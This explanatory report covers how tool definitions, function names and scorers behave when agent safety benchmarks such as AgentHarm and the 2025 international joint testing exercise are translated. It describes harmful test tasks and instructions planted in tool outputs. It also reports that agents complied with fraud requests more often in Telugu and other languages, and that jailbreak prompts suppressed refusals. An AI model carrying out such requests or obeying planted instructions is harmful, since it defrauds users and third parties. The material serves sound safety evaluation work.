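# Translating tool definitions and function names when agent safety tests are moved to other languages

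## The parts of a tool definition and what reads them

An AI agent is a language model that can act by calling tools. Tools are ordinary programs, supplied by a developer, that send an email, search a database or move money. An agent safety test gives the agent harmful requests and records whether it carries them out. Test authors usually write in English, so testing whether an agent behaves as safely in Hindi or Arabic requires translating an existing test.

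Translating a chatbot test means translating its questions. An agent test also includes a tool definition (or schema) for each tool, a piece of structured text that gives the tool's name, what it does and which arguments it takes. The model has no other information about the tool. This text is nearly always in English, and the organisers of an international agent safety test in 2025 had to decide which parts of it to translate. The choice is awkward because other software relies on some of the same text. The model reads the whole definition, while the program behind the tool compares only the name and arguments, letter by letter, with its own code. Later a scorer, the software that marks the test, searches the record of the run for some of the same strings.

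### How a tool call works

Take a tool for transferring money. Its English definition might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "transfer_money",
  "description": "Sends money from the customer's account to another person.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "recipient": {"type": "string", "description": "Name of the payee"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "Amount in rupees"},
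      "account": {"type": "string", "enum": ["savings", "current"]}
    },
    "required": ["recipient", "amount", "account"]
  }
}
```

Here `transfer_money` is the function name, and `recipient`, `amount` and `account` are the argument fields. The list after `enum` contains the only values `account` may take.

Suppose the agent has access to an elderly woman's bank account, and her grandson types in Hindi: "दादी को बताए बिना उनके बचत खाते से आशा को 50,000 रुपये भेज दो" (without telling Grandma, send 50,000 rupees from her savings account to Asha). OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the process into five steps. The developer's program sends the request to the model along with the tool definition. If the model complies, it returns a structured call with the name `transfer_money` and the arguments `recipient: "Asha"`, `amount: 50000`, `account: "savings"`. The developer's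 program, not the model, runs the function with that name. It then sends the output back to the model, which either writes a final reply or makes another call.

The model reads a tool definition as part of its prompt. OpenAI inserts the definition into the system message, the block of standing instructions that precedes the conversation, in a syntax the model was trained on. Anthropic's template, printed in *Define tools*, consists of an English opening sentence, formatting instructions, the definitions, and the developer's system prompt, in that order. A tester who translates every translatable word of a definition into Hindi therefore still gets a mixed-language prompt, with Anthropic's English around the definitions and English keywords such as `type` and `required` inside them.

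The program tolerates much less variation in names than the model does. In one of OpenAI's code samples, the program checks the function name against `get_weather` and `send_email`, reads the email's arguments from the keys `to` and `body`, and raises an "Unknown function" error for any other name. Even a correct Hindi translation of `to` would not match the key this code looks up.

### Who reads which part

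The table lists the parts a tester could translate, using the money transfer as the example. The last column gives the likely damage from changing only that part.

| Part | Example | Read by | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "You are a banking assistant" | Model | Code keeps working; a translated tool name in the prompt may lead the model to call a tool that does not exist |
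| Request | The grandson's sentence | Model, and any judge model | The model may copy Hindi words into arguments that need English |
| Function name | `transfer_money` | Model, program, scorer | The program finds no such tool, and the scorer finds no such call |
| Argument field | `recipient` | Model, program, scorer | The program misses an argument it requires |
| Allowed-value list | `savings`, `current` | Model, program | The model picks a listed value that the program does not know |
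| Argument value | "Asha" | Program, scorer | A lookup fails, or the scorer marks a sensible answer wrong |
| Description | "Sends money from…" | Model | Code keeps working; the model's behaviour may change |
| Result | "Sent to Asha, reference 8841" | Model, sometimes the scorer | A name or label that the model copies into its next call may no longer match |
| Error message | "No payee with that name" | Model, sometimes the program | The model may not correct itself; code that searches for the English wording misses it |

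Descriptions are the easiest part of a tool definition to translate, since no program depends on their wording. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance", so translating only the descriptions may change the model's behaviour considerably, even though it leaves all the code intact.

Argument values cause different errors because the model writes them anew for each call. Google Cloud's *Function calling reference* includes a toy weather function that looks up cities in a table with entries such as "Boston, MA" and returns "unknown" for everything else. The lookup would fail for "बोस्टन", but also for "Boston" without the state, so value errors can occur within one language too. When a value has the right meaning but is in a language the tool does not accept, the error is called a value language mismatch.

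OpenAI's strict mode forces the model's calls to match the tool definition, so the model cannot rename `recipient`. It does not fix a mismatch between the definition and the program, and it can make the effects worse. If a tester translates the account list in the definition but not in the program, the model can send only "बचत", the program recognises only "savings", and every transfer fails. OpenAI's Responses interface tries to apply strict mode by default, while Chat Completions leaves it off. That difference alone could lead two teams testing the same model to count different numbers of malformed calls.

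Anthropic lets developers attach sample inputs to a tool, and these must match its definition. The API checks them and rejects the whole request if they do not match. Someone who renames the fields in the definition but forgets the samples will find out immediately, which makes this mistake easier to catch than most of those in the table.

Model Context Protocol is a common standard through which servers offer tools to models. *Tools* (2026), part of its specification, distinguishes two types of error in tool calls. A call to a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error, which the client (the program running the model) may pass on to the model. A badly formatted date produces an execution error, which the client should pass on so that the model can correct the date and retry. A model that translates a value can therefore usually correct its mistake, but one that translates a function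 name may not get the chance.

Models also make malformed calls when nothing has been translated. *Better Models*, an essay from July 2026, describes two recent Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, that sometimes added invented fields when calling the file-editing tool in a program called Pi. Pi rejected these calls even though the edit itself was usually correct. Older Claude models did not do this. A tester needs to know how often the same model makes such errors in English, with the same tools, before attributing any of them to Hindi.

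### One request under three conditions

Researchers who move a test into another language mostly choose one of three arrangements. In the first, an English interface, they translate the request but leave the system prompt and tool definitions in English. In the second, localized descriptions, they also translate the descriptions but keep function names and argument fields in English. In the third, fully localized tools, they translate the names and fields as well. The grandson's request is the same Hindi sentence in every column below.

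| | English interface | Localized descriptions | Fully localized tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Sends money from the customer's account to another person. | ग्राहक के खाते से किसी दूसरे व्यक्ति को पैसे भेजता है। | ग्राहक के खाते से किसी दूसरे व्यक्ति को पैसे भेजता है। |
| Function name | `transfer_money` | `transfer_money` | `paise_bhejen` |
| Argument fields | `recipient`, `amount`, `account` | `recipient`, `amount`, `account` | `praptkarta`, `rashi`, `khata` |
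| Allowed accounts | `savings`, `current` | `savings`, `current` | `बचत`, `चालू` |
| Call the program expects | `transfer_money` with "Asha", 50000, "savings" | `transfer_money` with "Asha", 50000, "savings" | `paise_bhejen` with "आशा", 50000, "बचत" |

The expected call is identical in the first two columns, so a tester can use the original program and scorer for both. Localizing only the descriptions therefore takes little extra work, and any difference between those two columns comes from the language of the descriptions. Full localization takes more work because the tester must either change the program, its records of payees and the scorer along with the definition, or write code that converts Hindi calls back into English ones.

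In the first two columns, unlike the third, the model also has to do a little translation between the request and the call. It has to write "आशा" as "Asha" and choose `savings` for "बचत". It can find `savings` in the list of allowed accounts, but the definition doesn't specify that the bank stores payees in Latin letters. It would help to add that to the field's description if the test is meant to measure refusals rather than guesswork.

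### Which characters a name may contain

The Hindi names in the last column are in Latin letters because the main commercial APIs restrict names to a small set of characters. Anthropic accepts function names of up to 128 characters, using upper- or lowercase letters a to z, digits, underscores and hyphens. Google Cloud also allows dots, but limits names to 64 characters and requires them to start with a letter or underscore. OpenAI's function-calling guide gives no character rule, though the API evidently enforces one. Developers in a forum thread, *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, quote a pattern that permits letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, and one reports that the API rejected a 66-character name for exceeding a 64-character limit.

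Argument fields have their own rules. Google Cloud limits their names to unaccented letters, digits and underscores, also with a maximum of 64 characters. For Anthropic, the evidence comes from error messages posted by users. The message in *Understanding the invalid_request_error in Claude 3.7* allows letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, up to 64 characters. The one posted by the user sierralabsautomation in *Anthropic Models 400 Error in Agent With Notion Tool* also allows dots. None of these patterns allows Arabic or Chinese characters, or Devanagari, the script of Hindi. They also exclude accented letters, so a German tester cannot name a tool `überweisen` and must use `ueberweisen` instead.

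The Model Context Protocol recommends much the same characters for function names but doesn't require them, and the checker in its Python library, Model Context Protocol's *tool_name_validation*, returns a verdict with a list of warnings. Model Context Protocol's *Specify Format for Tool Names* proposed the pattern to avoid the parsing problems that spaces and commas cause and to match what major client programs already used. Argument fields "may contain arbitrary Unicode", according to Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Standardization*, which covers practically every script in use. A server could therefore offer a tool named `पैसे_भेजें` with Hindi fields and violate only a recommendation, but the tool would still have to meet the stricter rules of whichever company's API connects it to a model.

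The protocol has one field meant for people to read, the display title. The maintainers added it in the June 2025 revision so that the function name could remain an identifier for programs, according to the list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A tester can translate the title freely, but because it is meant for display, the translation may change what the user sees without changing the model's prompt.

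"Fully localized" can mean two things for a language with its own script. The tester can transliterate the names, as in `paise_bhejen`. The APIs accept such names, but the text is odd because Hindi has several informal spellings in Latin letters, and a model could reasonably write `bhejein` or `bhejo` instead. Strict mode would prevent that mismatch. Alternatively, the tester can bypass the tool interface by pasting the definitions into the system prompt as ordinary Hindi text, asking the model to write its calls in a set format, and extracting them from the reply with custom code. This works with any script because no API checks the names, but the model can't use the call syntax it learned in training, and the tester can't use strict mode. If the English version of the test uses the regular tool interface and the Hindi version uses pasted text, the comparison mixes the effect of the language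 with the effect of the interface, so the tester should run the English version as pasted text too.

### Exact match and safety scoring

Scorers come in two broad types, and translation affects each differently. Exact-match scoring marks a call correct only if its name, fields and values match those of an accepted answer. The standard example is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which ranks models by how accurately they call functions. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a "language-independent" framework that uses abstract syntax trees. A parser produces a syntax tree by splitting a line of code into its parts. Comparing trees lets the scorer ignore spacing and argument order and check only whether the right function received the right values in the right fields.

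Exact matching is independent of the programming language but not of the human language. If the accepted recipient is "Asha" and the model writes "आशा", the call is marked wrong, though a Hindi speaker would consider it correct. This can be defensible in a measure of ability, because a bank that stores names in Latin letters would fail to find the payee. But the score doesn't distinguish a model that misunderstood the request from one that understood it and answered in the wrong script.

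Safety scoring measures whether the agent carried out the harmful task. AgentHarm, a benchmark from Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, contains 110 explicitly malicious tasks (440 with variants) in 11 categories such as fraud and harassment. The tasks use 104 synthetic tools, which imitate real services without connecting to them. Most of the grading uses hand-written checks of whether the agent called the expected functions in the expected order and with the right details, such as the correct email address. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic. A run that passes only some of the checks gets a partial harm score. A separate judge model reads all of the agent's messages to determine whether the agent refused.

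In one task, the user asks the agent to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport. The search tool returns two sites if the query contains the English word "passport", and otherwise returns a message that no sites match. If the request is in Hindi and the agent searches for "नकली पासपोर्ट", it gets no results, so it never finds the forger's address or sends the email. It fails most of the checks and earns little or no harm score, even though it tried to buy a forged passport. Andriushchenko and colleagues list both causes of this problem among the benchmark's limitations, noting that the prompts are only in English and that the grading criteria depend on the benchmark's own tools.

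A translated field can have the same effect. Suppose a tester renames `recipient` to `praptkarta` in the definition of the money-transfer tool but not in the program. The model does what the grandson asks and sends `praptkarta: "आशा"`. The program still requires `recipient`, so it returns an error and no money moves. A grader that checks for a completed transfer to Asha then gives this agent the same harm score as one that refused, even though it attempted the theft.

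Declining a harmful request because it is harmful is a refusal. Not carrying it out because the model misunderstood it, or could not work the tool, is a capability failure. A harm score runs the two together, and a little arithmetic shows how badly that can mislead. If *r* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *c* is the share of the rest that it manages to complete, then the share of completed harmful requests is

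*h* = (1 − *r*) × *c*.

A model might refuse half of the requests in English and complete 90 percent of the rest, so that *h* is 45 percent. In Hindi, the same model might refuse only 30 percent but have trouble using the tools and complete just half of what it attempts, so that *h* is 35 percent. The model then looks ten percentage points safer in Hindi, although it refuses far less often. If a developer fixed the tools and the completion rate rose to 90 percent, *h* in Hindi would rise to 63 percent without any change to the model.

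Even in English, agents don't fully complete every harmful task they attempt. On AgentHarm, GPT-4o mini refused 22 percent of the tasks and had a harm score of 62.5 percent, about 15 points below what it would have scored by fully completing everything it did not refuse. For the more capable GPT-4o, which refused 48.9 percent and scored 48.4, the shortfall was under 3 points. These figures are rough, since an agent can earn partial credit before it refuses, but they suggest that the weaker model got more of its apparent safety from incompetence. Both models date from 2024, and current ones are much better at using tools. A faulty translation can still block them, because a program won't accept a field it wasn't written to handle, however skilled the model is.

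The usual remedy is a benign control, a harmless task that needs the same tools. AgentHarm pairs each harmful task with one. The benign version of the fake-passport order is an email to a consular office about a lost passport. If models almost never refuse the benign tasks, their success rate on those tasks estimates *c*. In the imaginary example, the model attempted 50 percent of requests in English (45 divided by 0.9) and 70 percent in Hindi (35 divided by 0.5).

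This works only if the harmful and harmless tasks are about equally hard, as they roughly were on AgentHarm. Under a jailbreak prompt that suppressed most refusals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9 percent on the harmful tasks it did not refuse and 82 percent on the benign set, while GPT-4o scored 84.2 and 89.9 percent. Translation can make one task harder than the other. The search tool for forgers depends on an English keyword. The benign version may use a different search tool with a different keyword or none, and then the control would not detect a failure to match the English keyword. For the money transfer, a good control is a request from the account holder herself to send Asha the same 50,000 rupees from the same savings account, through the same translated fields.

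## The 2025 international agent safety test that translated its tools

In 2025, AI institutes from eight countries and the European Commission tested agents in nine languages and translated parts of the tools as well as the tasks. It was their third joint exercise as members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's summary that July, *International joint testing exercise*, lists the choice of which tool parts to translate among the issues the test raised. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account, with an appendix on each language other than English. The participants cared more about how to run such a test than about the scores, which are hard to compare.

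Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Each language had 156 tasks and about 132 tools. In 93 tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. In 38, the request was harmless, but a tool returned text containing a planted instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. The other 25 were harmless requests that an agent could handle carelessly, for example by posting a file of tweets when one contains a password.

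Most tasks came from public English benchmarks, including 32 from AgentHarm, and Kenya's institute wrote ten new ones. Some of those benchmarks use a language model to generate the tools' replies. The organisers wrote ordinary programs instead, so that replies would not vary from run to run, but this probably made the test more sensitive to translation. A language model simulating a bank may well accept "Asha" for "आशा", whereas a simple program will reject it unless the programmer has allowed for both.

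The participants tested two agents, whose names they withheld. Model A was a large closed model. Model B was a smaller open-weights model whose developer supports only three of the nine languages (English, French and Hindi). Singapore ran each model once in each language. People from the institutes then labelled the runs, as did two judge models, C and D. Model D's developer says the model supports only English.

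### The translation rules

The institutes agreed to follow the coding practice of each language. Teams would translate function and variable names only where programmers commonly do so in that language, or where translating them "helped surface potential failure points". They would translate the text of docstrings, the descriptions that Python programmers write inside a function, but not keywords. They would translate a value such as a person's name only if that was realistic, and would then change it in both the task and the tool. The institutes also machine-translated the system prompt into each language.

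Three teams describe what they did with the code, and all three left the names in English.

| | Farsi (Canada) | Telugu (Canada) | Hindi (Singapore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function and variable names | English | English | English |
| Docstrings | English | English | Not stated, but at least one had an English example |
| People's names | Farsi script | Telugu script | Hindi in at least some tasks |
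| Other text in tool inputs and outputs | Farsi, except emails, web addresses, user IDs, passwords and file names | Telugu, with technical words transliterated | A mixture, with local substitutes such as Airtel Money for the Kenyan service M-Pesa |

The Japanese team mentions a policy for variable names, docstrings and arguments but does not say what it was. The appendices on French, Kiswahili, Korean and Mandarin do not describe how the teams handled code. It is therefore unclear whether anyone translated function names.

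The Farsi and Telugu versions have English names and docstrings, but the system prompt and much of the tools' input and output are in the local language, so they don't fit any of the three usual arrangements. For the money transfer, this would mean keeping `transfer_money`, `recipient` and the English description, but storing the payee as "ఆశ" and returning the confirmation in Telugu.

The argument for following local practice is that a safety test should resemble what people will use. According to the Canadian team, Telugu rarely appears in code, even in docstrings. A test full of Telugu function names would therefore detect failures that hardly any Telugu speaker would encounter.

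This makes scores harder to compare across languages. If the Korean team followed the general rule and translated its docstrings, an agent working in Korean would read Korean descriptions while an agent working in Farsi read English ones. A gap between their scores could then come from the requests or from the descriptions. The clause about failure points makes comparison even harder. If a team translates a name because the translation is likely to break something, the test will overstate how often tools break in that language, and another team may not make the same choice.

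Judgments about what was realistic were also partly guesswork. The Canadian team translated text inside the Farsi tools, then wrote that further work was needed to identify real situations in which tools contain Farsi text. Local practice, if someone has checked it, seems a reasonable basis for estimating how risky an agent is for Telugu speakers, but it is a poor basis for ranking Telugu against Korean.

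### Names that stopped matching

The clearest failures involved people's names. The Canadian team had written names in Telugu script in both the prompts and the tools. In some runs the model converted a name back into Latin letters before calling the tool, the tool found no match, and the task failed. The model had introduced a value language mismatch even though the translation was consistent.

In one Hindi task, one agent turned the Hindi names into English and failed, while another copied them unchanged and succeeded. In a different task, an agent translated the phrase "रिटेल एजेंट" (retail agent) to match an English example in the docstring, completed the task, and put the Hindi phrase back in its final answer. That example showed which language to use. Perhaps the agent that failed on the names would have copied them if a tool description had included an instruction to do so.

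A similar case occurred in Mandarin, in a task (asb_6) that required Chinese names. The agents planned and replied in Chinese but sent English arguments to the tools, and completed only part of the task. In three other Mandarin tasks, tool calls failed with errors, such as no matches for the search parameters. The Australian team, which analysed Mandarin, doesn't say whether translation caused those errors.

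The Kenyan team reports that many Kiswahili leakage tasks failed for technical reasons, such as nonexistent file paths. A partly translated path would cause this error, but so would an ordinary bug. The French, Japanese and Korean appendices describe no specific mismatch.

Translators caused some of the mismatches. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that a name or parameter sometimes changed in the task but not in the tool, and that participants could not fully test every translated function. Most countries began with machine translation and corrected it by hand. Farsi was especially hard to check because it runs right to left and the surrounding code runs left to right. The division of labour probably made errors harder to catch. Kenya's institute, for instance, translated tools but had access to the models only through the exercise's lead, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*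 (2026), so it could not test the tools with a model on its own.

The Hindi team suggests replacing exact comparisons with fuzzy matching, which accepts small differences, or with matching by meaning. Fuzzy matching alone would not match "आशा" with "Asha", which have no characters in common, so the tool would first have to convert one script into the other. Looser matching could also hide a real weakness, since a hospital that stores patients' names in Telugu script may also reject a search in Latin letters. A tester needs to know whether the real system would have accepted the call before loosening the comparison.

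### How a broken tool affected the score

Annotators marked each run pass or fail, using different criteria for the three types of task. Seah and colleagues don't report how each run above was labeled, but the criteria limit which label it could have received.

| Type of task | Number | Label if a tool fails | What the score then suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | Fail, for partial execution, once the agent has started | The agent is unsafe, which is correct |
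| Harmless request with a planted instruction | 38 | Pass if the instruction has no effect; fail if the agent carries out part of it | The agent may look safe because it never read or understood the instruction |
| Harmless but risky request | 25 | Fail, for inability to use the tools | The agent looks unsafe although it did no harm |

The international test's grading works better for harmful requests than AgentHarm's, because only an outright refusal passes. An agent that tries to rob a grandmother but sends the wrong field name still fails, whereas AgentHarm would give the blocked attempt little or no harm score.

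Both models did better in Farsi than in English when the user's request was harmless, even when the tool output contained a planted instruction. The Canadian team concluded that the models were worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, not more cautious. It had seen many more failed tool calls in Farsi, and agents that set out to do something harmful often finished it in English but only got partway in Farsi. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

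The most extreme result in the exercise is open to a similar doubt. On 13 fraud tasks with planted instructions, Model A passed 4 in English, 3 in Japanese and 1 in Mandarin, but all 13 in Kiswahili. The Kenyan team describes the model as highly effective on these tasks. It would be odd for a model to resist these attacks so much better in Kiswahili than in English. It seems at least as likely that a tool never delivered the instruction, or that the criteria were interpreted differently.

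Annotators could also mark a run "NA" if a technical failure made it impossible to tell whether the agent would have behaved safely. The official pass rate divides passes by all tasks, so an NA lowers the score just as a fail does. The Korean team seems to have dropped the NA runs instead, then averaged the fraud and leakage rates. Its pass rate for Model A on fraud is 34.25 percent, which matches 25 passes out of 73 but no whole number of passes out of the 77 fraud tasks. Its other three Korean rates fit 30 out of 67, 13 out of 58 and 9 out of 49.

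If that is right, the team left out 49 of Model B's 156 Korean runs. Model B passed 22 tasks, or 14 percent of the full set, but the team reports 20.39 percent. That six-point difference is larger than the gap the team reports between the model's Korean and English results (20.39 against 23.98 percent). Broken tools may not explain all the missing runs. The Australian team says NA labels in Mandarin often came from Model B reaching a 25-step limit.

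### What the scores show

Model A passed between about 33 and 57 percent of tasks depending on the language, with an average of 46 percent. Model B passed between 14 and 35 percent, with an average of 23 percent. The two models' combined pass rate was about 40 percent in English and 37 percent in Hindi. English was Model A's best language, but Model B did better in French (35 percent) than in English (24 percent).

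Each model ran the 156 tasks only once in each language, so a gap of less than about 11 percentage points between two languages could easily be chance. Labels also varied between the Japanese and Australian annotators, who both checked the English runs. For Model B on the 25 harmless but risky tasks, one team reported a pass rate of 28 percent and the other 12 percent.

The tools often didn't work even in English, where agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the benign tasks. For example, one imitation of GitHub's search did not support the site's usual search syntax, but agents kept using that syntax anyway. On leakage tasks, annotators recorded that Model A was unable to use the tools in about 14 percent of its Telugu runs, compared with 1.3 percent in English.

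The overall pass rate combines refusals of harmful requests with completions of harmless ones. The pass rate on the 93 harmful requests is easier to interpret because only refusals pass, which makes it a refusal rate. For French, Kiswahili and Mandarin, the figures below combine the teams' separate rates for the 64 fraud tasks and 29 leakage tasks.

| Language | Model A refused | Model B refused |
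|---|---|---|
| English | 49% | 33% |
| Japanese | 44% | 27% |
| French | 43% | Higher than in English |
| Hindi | 41% | 31% |
| Kiswahili | 33% | 13% |
| Mandarin | 31% | 26% |
| Telugu | 22% | 19% |

English has the highest refusal rate for Model A and the second highest, after French, for Model B. This advantage is more consistent than the overall scores suggest. Chance could explain Model A's eight-point gap between English and Hindi, but probably not its 27-point gap between English and Telugu. In one Kenyan task, the user asks the agent to pose as the phone company Safaricom and get a customer to update a mobile-money PIN through a fake link. Both models refused in English and complied in Telugu.

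The Korean team compared the English and Korean labels for the same task and model in 239 pairs. The agent passed in English and failed in Korean in 50 pairs, and did the reverse in only 9. If language made no difference, those two counts should have been about equal. Different annotators may account for some of the imbalance, but probably not for a ratio of more than five to one.

The judge models were not good enough to replace the annotators. Model C disagreed with the annotators on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and Model D on 23 to 41 percent. The judges had no NA option, so they had to call a broken run either safe or unsafe. They were usually too lenient, often because they passed an agent that had started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question.

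There were large exceptions. On English leakage tasks with planted instructions, the Japanese team found that a judge passed Model A 28 percent of the time, while people passed it 84 percent. In another Kenyan task, both agents wrote a fraudulent payment instruction in English and in Telugu. Model D, as judge, failed the English version and passed the Telugu one, but the human annotators saw no difference between the languages.

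### Why the effect of translating tools remains unknown

To measure the effect of translating a tool, a tester needs to run the same tasks in the same language with two versions of the tool, one translated and one in English. The exercise did not include this comparison. Its English runs used English tools, English requests and an English system prompt, so they differed from the Hindi runs in all three. Two teams ran extra variations to study other questions. The Korean team varied the models' size and temperature (a setting for how random the output is), and the French team tried a different agent model and a new prompt for the judges. A later experiment with harmful web-retrieval requests did vary the language of the tool descriptions.

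The Canadian team left function names, variable names and docstrings in English, so translating those parts can't have caused Model A's refusal rate to drop from 49 percent in English to 22 percent in Telugu. Either translating the request, the system prompt and the values was enough to cause the drop, or the annotators differed a great deal. A tester who keeps the interface in English therefore can't assume that refusals will stay at their English level. It is still unknown whether Telugu docstrings would have lowered refusals further or raised them.

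Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of translation errors in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, an agent benchmark machine-translated into ten languages and partly checked by experts. They attribute 55 percent of the performance gap with English to the models themselves and find that faulty translation affects at least 6.4 percent of all combinations of scenario and language. The 6.4 percent figure does not carry over to the joint exercise, because it is a lower bound and the benchmark measures ability rather than refusal. But a similar analysis would have let the institutes estimate how many of the Farsi failures came from their own translation errors.

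### Later guidance

Two later publications from official and industry bodies deal with related problems, but neither advises testers which parts of a tool to translate. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) describes a follow-up by the Singapore and Korean institutes that did not compare languages. Three agents worked through 12 office and customer-service scenarios, such as sending welcome emails to new employees without leaking the passwords in their predecessors' files. Most of the tools were adapted from software in real use because the 2025 tools had been unrealistic.

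The follow-up handles broken runs much better. The judge model scores correctness and safety separately. If the agent never reaches the step where it could have leaked something, the safety criterion for that step becomes NA (not applicable) and doesn't count toward the safety score. Baek and colleagues report the share of NAs alongside that score. In one set of runs, Model C (a different model from the 2025 judge) met 80.2 percent of the safety criteria that applied, but 19.1 percent of all the criteria were NA. The Farsi team could have counted how often the agent never faced the attack if it had scored its planted instructions this way.

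The follow-up also shows roughly how much scores can move without any translation. The two institutes built their test environments independently, then ran the same models on the same scenarios. On Singapore's six scenarios, Model B was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3 percent of runs in Singapore's environment and 35 percent in Korea's. Rebuilding the tools shifted the result by 23 points, nearly as much as the difference between English and Telugu refusals in 2025. A team that rewrites its tools while translating them could easily confuse the two effects.

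In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published advice on multilingual testing for weapons and cyber risks. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends checking judge models separately in each language, reporting results by language instead of as one total, and not relying only on machine-translated English benchmarks. These recommendations match the problems in the 2025 test, although the Forum cites the network's second exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which tested conversations rather than agents.

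The Forum says that adversarial testing should increasingly cover agents and tool use, but it gives no advice on tool names, fields or descriptions. Its most relevant point is a warning about attackers who plant non-English instructions in documents, web pages or tool outputs, where screening designed for English may miss them. A test that keeps every tool result in English would not include such an attack.

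## Arabic tool definitions compared with English ones

The international test had no pair of runs that differed only in the language of the tools. A benchmark from Saudi Arabia's social insurance agency has hundreds of such pairs, though all its tasks are harmless. In *Arabic Prompts with English Tools*, Kubrak, El-Moselhy and colleagues (2026) translated the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard into Arabic and ran five open models on both versions. The models usually called tools more accurately when the definitions were in English, even when the request was in Arabic. The size of the difference is much less certain than its direction, and some of the difference may come from the scoring.

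### How the comparison worked

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil et al., 2025) uses functions that come partly from experts and partly from users. Kubrak and colleagues translated the system prompts, requests and tool definitions, then ran all eight combinations of English and Arabic. They ran each with native calling, where models use the call format learned in training, and with prompt-based calling, where models write the call as text in the reply, for a total of 16 combinations.

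The tasks fall into 14 types. Some need one call, some need several calls at once (parallel calls), and some are conversations in which a tool or an argument may be missing. In one type, irrelevance detection, none of the tools fits the request, so the model should not call any.

The models were gpt-oss-20b, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Qwen3 4B and a "thinking" version of Qwen3 4B that reasons before it answers. Only Qwen3 30B and the ordinary Qwen3 4B were tested on all 16 combinations, while the other three were tested only with native calling. This gave 784 runs, where a run is one model's accuracy on one task type under one combination. For each part of the prompt, the runs form 392 pairs that differ only in that part's language.

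| Part in English or Arabic | English scored higher | Tie | Arabic scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 350 | 32 | 10 |
| Tool definition | 322 | 33 | 37 |

The language of the system prompt mattered much less. English had a small but statistically significant advantage (p ≈ 0.005), though most pairs had similar scores. Native calling scored higher than prompt-based calling in 117 pairs and lower in 90, a difference that could be due to chance. That result is mildly reassuring for testers who have to paste Arabic definitions into the prompt because an API rejects Arabic names, although the comparison covers only two Qwen models.

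### Why win counts do not give the size of an effect

A win shows only which of two scores was higher, so a pair counts as one English win whether the scores were 80.5 and 80 percent or 80 and 40 percent. If each of the 350 English wins had been by half a point, Arabic requests would have lowered scores by less than half a point on average. If each had been by 30 points, the win count would have been the same, but the average drop would have been about 27 points.

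The counts therefore can't show whether translating the request does more damage than translating the definitions, though Kubrak and colleagues describe the effect of translating the definitions as slightly less severe. They report an average accuracy drop of 5–10% for translated requests, without specifying whether they mean percentage points, and give no average for translated definitions.

Even the 5–10 percent is hard to reconcile with the individual scores they describe. They say models typically scored 70–95 percent with English requests and 50–75 percent with Arabic ones on tasks that involve parallel calls or a choice between several tools. These tasks make up six of the 14 types, so a 20-point loss on them alone would lower the overall average by almost 9 points. With the large losses they also report on conversations, the true average loss may be at the top of their range or above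 it.

The statistical tests also overstate the evidence. Kubrak and colleagues report p-values of about zero for requests and definitions, but the 392 pairs are not independent, since the same model on the same task type appears in four or eight of them. The two Qwen models that ran all 16 combinations supply 224 pairs, more than half. Many of the ties are also uninformative. gpt-oss-20b scored zero on all four types of parallel task in both languages, which accounts for 16 of the 32 ties between requests. Arabic is still unlikely to have been better, because 350 to 10 is too lopsided, but the result depends heavily on a few models.

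### Whether the two penalties compound

Kubrak and colleagues write in their abstract that Arabic requests lower accuracy by 5–10% regardless of the language of the tool definitions. In their results, they describe a "compounding language penalty", with the lowest scores when both the requests and the definitions are in Arabic. The two statements conflict only if "compounding" means that Arabic requests lower accuracy more when the definitions are also in Arabic. The invented scores below show the difference.

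| Request | English definitions | Arabic definitions, if the penalties add | Arabic definitions, if they compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 74 | 74 |
| Arabic | 72 | 66 | 58 |
| Cost of an Arabic request | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Whether or not the penalties for Arabic requests and Arabic definitions compound, the model does worst when both are in Arabic. Testing whether they compound requires the average score for each of the four combinations of request and definition language, which Kubrak and colleagues don't report. They rely instead on a scatter plot with accuracy on English requests on the horizontal axis and accuracy on Arabic requests on the vertical axis. Points for Arabic definitions are usually level with, or below, points for English definitions at the same horizontal position. But Arabic definitions usually lower the score for English requests too, so two points at the same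 horizontal position can represent different models or tasks. The plot is therefore weak evidence that the penalties compound.

English definitions generally worked better even when the request was in Arabic, which is the case that matters more to someone translating a test. Half of the 392 definition pairs, or 196, had Arabic requests. Even if all 37 Arabic wins and all 33 ties were in that half, English definitions won at least 126 of the 196. Kubrak and colleagues suggest that the models translate the request internally and match it to the English tools they saw in training, but they did not test this.

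A safety test with Arabic definitions would probably produce more capability failures than one with English definitions, which could make the model look safer. Irrelevance detection has a similar flaw on a small scale, because a model that can't work out how to call an Arabic tool is marked correct for not calling it. This may partly explain why Kubrak and colleagues found that scores on relevance and simple tasks fell least in Arabic.

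### Which names they translated and which answers they accepted

It is unclear whether the Arabic definitions had Arabic function names. Kubrak and colleagues say in one passage that they translated descriptions and parameter names. In another they include function names, and in the results they mention only descriptions. They may therefore have tested localized descriptions, fully localized tools or something in between. Commercial APIs restrict the characters allowed in function names, but those rules don't resolve the question because the team ran the models on its own rented servers. Anyone citing the result as evidence about function names would first need to check the translated definitions in the team's code, a modified copy of the Berkeley project's.

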